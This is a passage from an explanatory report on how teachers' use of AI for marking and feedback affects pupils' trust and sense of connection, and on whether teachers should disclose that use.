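In *Hand in Hand* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology found that half of US students agreed that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teacher. The question was about AI in class, so many students may have been thinking of their own use of a chatbot. They can also be wrong about the cause, since a pupil who already feels ignored may turn to a chatbot for that reason. The Turkish trial is better evidence of cause because it randomly gave AI to teachers, and their pupils were less motivated. However, it measured interest in the course, not closeness to the teacher.

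The English interviews were about marking itself. One teacher said of her pupils, "They want you to read their work." She thought they wrote partly to impress her and to show her who they were, and would stop putting effort into their writing if she ran it through a machine. Another liked telling pupils that an example in their essay had interested him, and expected to lose some of that rapport if a machine did the marking. A pupil agreed that it would be demotivating to know "no one's ever going to check it".

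Some pupils also saw benefits in AI marking. One pointed out that a teacher with 30 pieces to mark in a couple of days might rush, so AI could give more thorough feedback. Another hoped that a teacher who spent less time marking could cover more in class. The pupils may have been polite about their teachers because a member of school staff was in the room. They had only heard a description of the tool, so they were imagining how AI feedback would feel.

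For some pupils, a machine could improve the relationship with their teacher. Doyle, Jakcsiova and colleagues cite research showing that knowing a pupil's social or ethnic background can affect how teachers judge the work. A boy who suspects his teacher of marking him down might trust her more if a separate check confirmed her marks. They also mention a study in which a chatbot combined with teacher support met students' need for connection better than a chatbot alone. That fits the teachers' view that pupils mostly need to know a person is involved.

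The subject of the writing probably matters too. Few pupils would probably feel neglected if software marked their vocabulary test, but more might if it marked their story about a grandparent's death. The 11 Punjab teachers who chose not to use AI to encourage pupils seem to have made a similar distinction. One used AI to analyse his pupils' marks but wouldn't let its forecast decide the grade of a student who had been in hospital, because the marks couldn't show that the student had been ill.

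### Telling pupils about AI

Teachers who use AI for feedback have to decide whether to say so. Some of Dangol's interviewees found that pupils noticed anyway. One student asked a science teacher whether ChatGPT had written some questions, because they were "weirdly worded". Other pupils accused a teacher of cheating when they saw ChatGPT on his screen. A teacher said she realised her principal was using AI because his writing had changed. Newer models write more naturally, so these clues are probably becoming rarer, and teachers will find it easier not to mention their use of AI.

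The Punjab teachers disagreed about whether to disclose their use of AI. One said he would always tell his students. Another expected students to dismiss any feedback they knew came from AI, but was happy to disclose AI marking based on a rubric, since he could explain how it worked. A third would tell older students but not younger ones, and thought parents who discovered AI-written messages would conclude that the school didn't care about their child.

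One experiment gives some support to the fear that pupils will dismiss AI feedback. In *AI or Human?*, Nazaretsky and colleagues (2024) had 457 university students evaluate feedback from AI and from people, first without knowing the source and then after being told. Once they knew, they thought less of the AI feedback and preferred the human feedback more strongly. The comments hadn't changed, so their quality can't explain the shift. But the study measured what students thought of the feedback, and they might have learned just as much from comments they liked less.

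A teacher could avoid this penalty by hiding her use of AI, but only until someone found out. The one student Farooq and colleagues interviewed said that discovering undisclosed use would be a reason to go to someone else for help. The student would accept AI-worded feedback if it contained the teacher's own reading of the work, but not if the teacher had pasted it in without reading it.

Farooq and colleagues therefore suggest that teachers disclose what they checked. A pupil can learn from "AI drafted these comments, but I read your essay and changed the second one" that his teacher read his work, whereas with "Written with AI" he would have to guess whether anyone had. The idea is also attractive because it commits the teacher to reading the essay, which keeps her in practice and lets her find out what the pupil misunderstood.

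It only works if the statement is true. Software could record a teacher's edits, but a teacher who read carefully and agreed with every comment would leave the same record as one who approved them without reading. A specific remark about the essay would be more convincing, at least until AI routinely made such remarks too.

Researchers haven't yet shown whether this kind of disclosure restores trust. They could test this by randomly giving some classes AI comments that the teacher had read and corrected, and others AI comments that nobody had read. They would tell each class which kind it was getting, then ask pupils how much they trusted their teacher.
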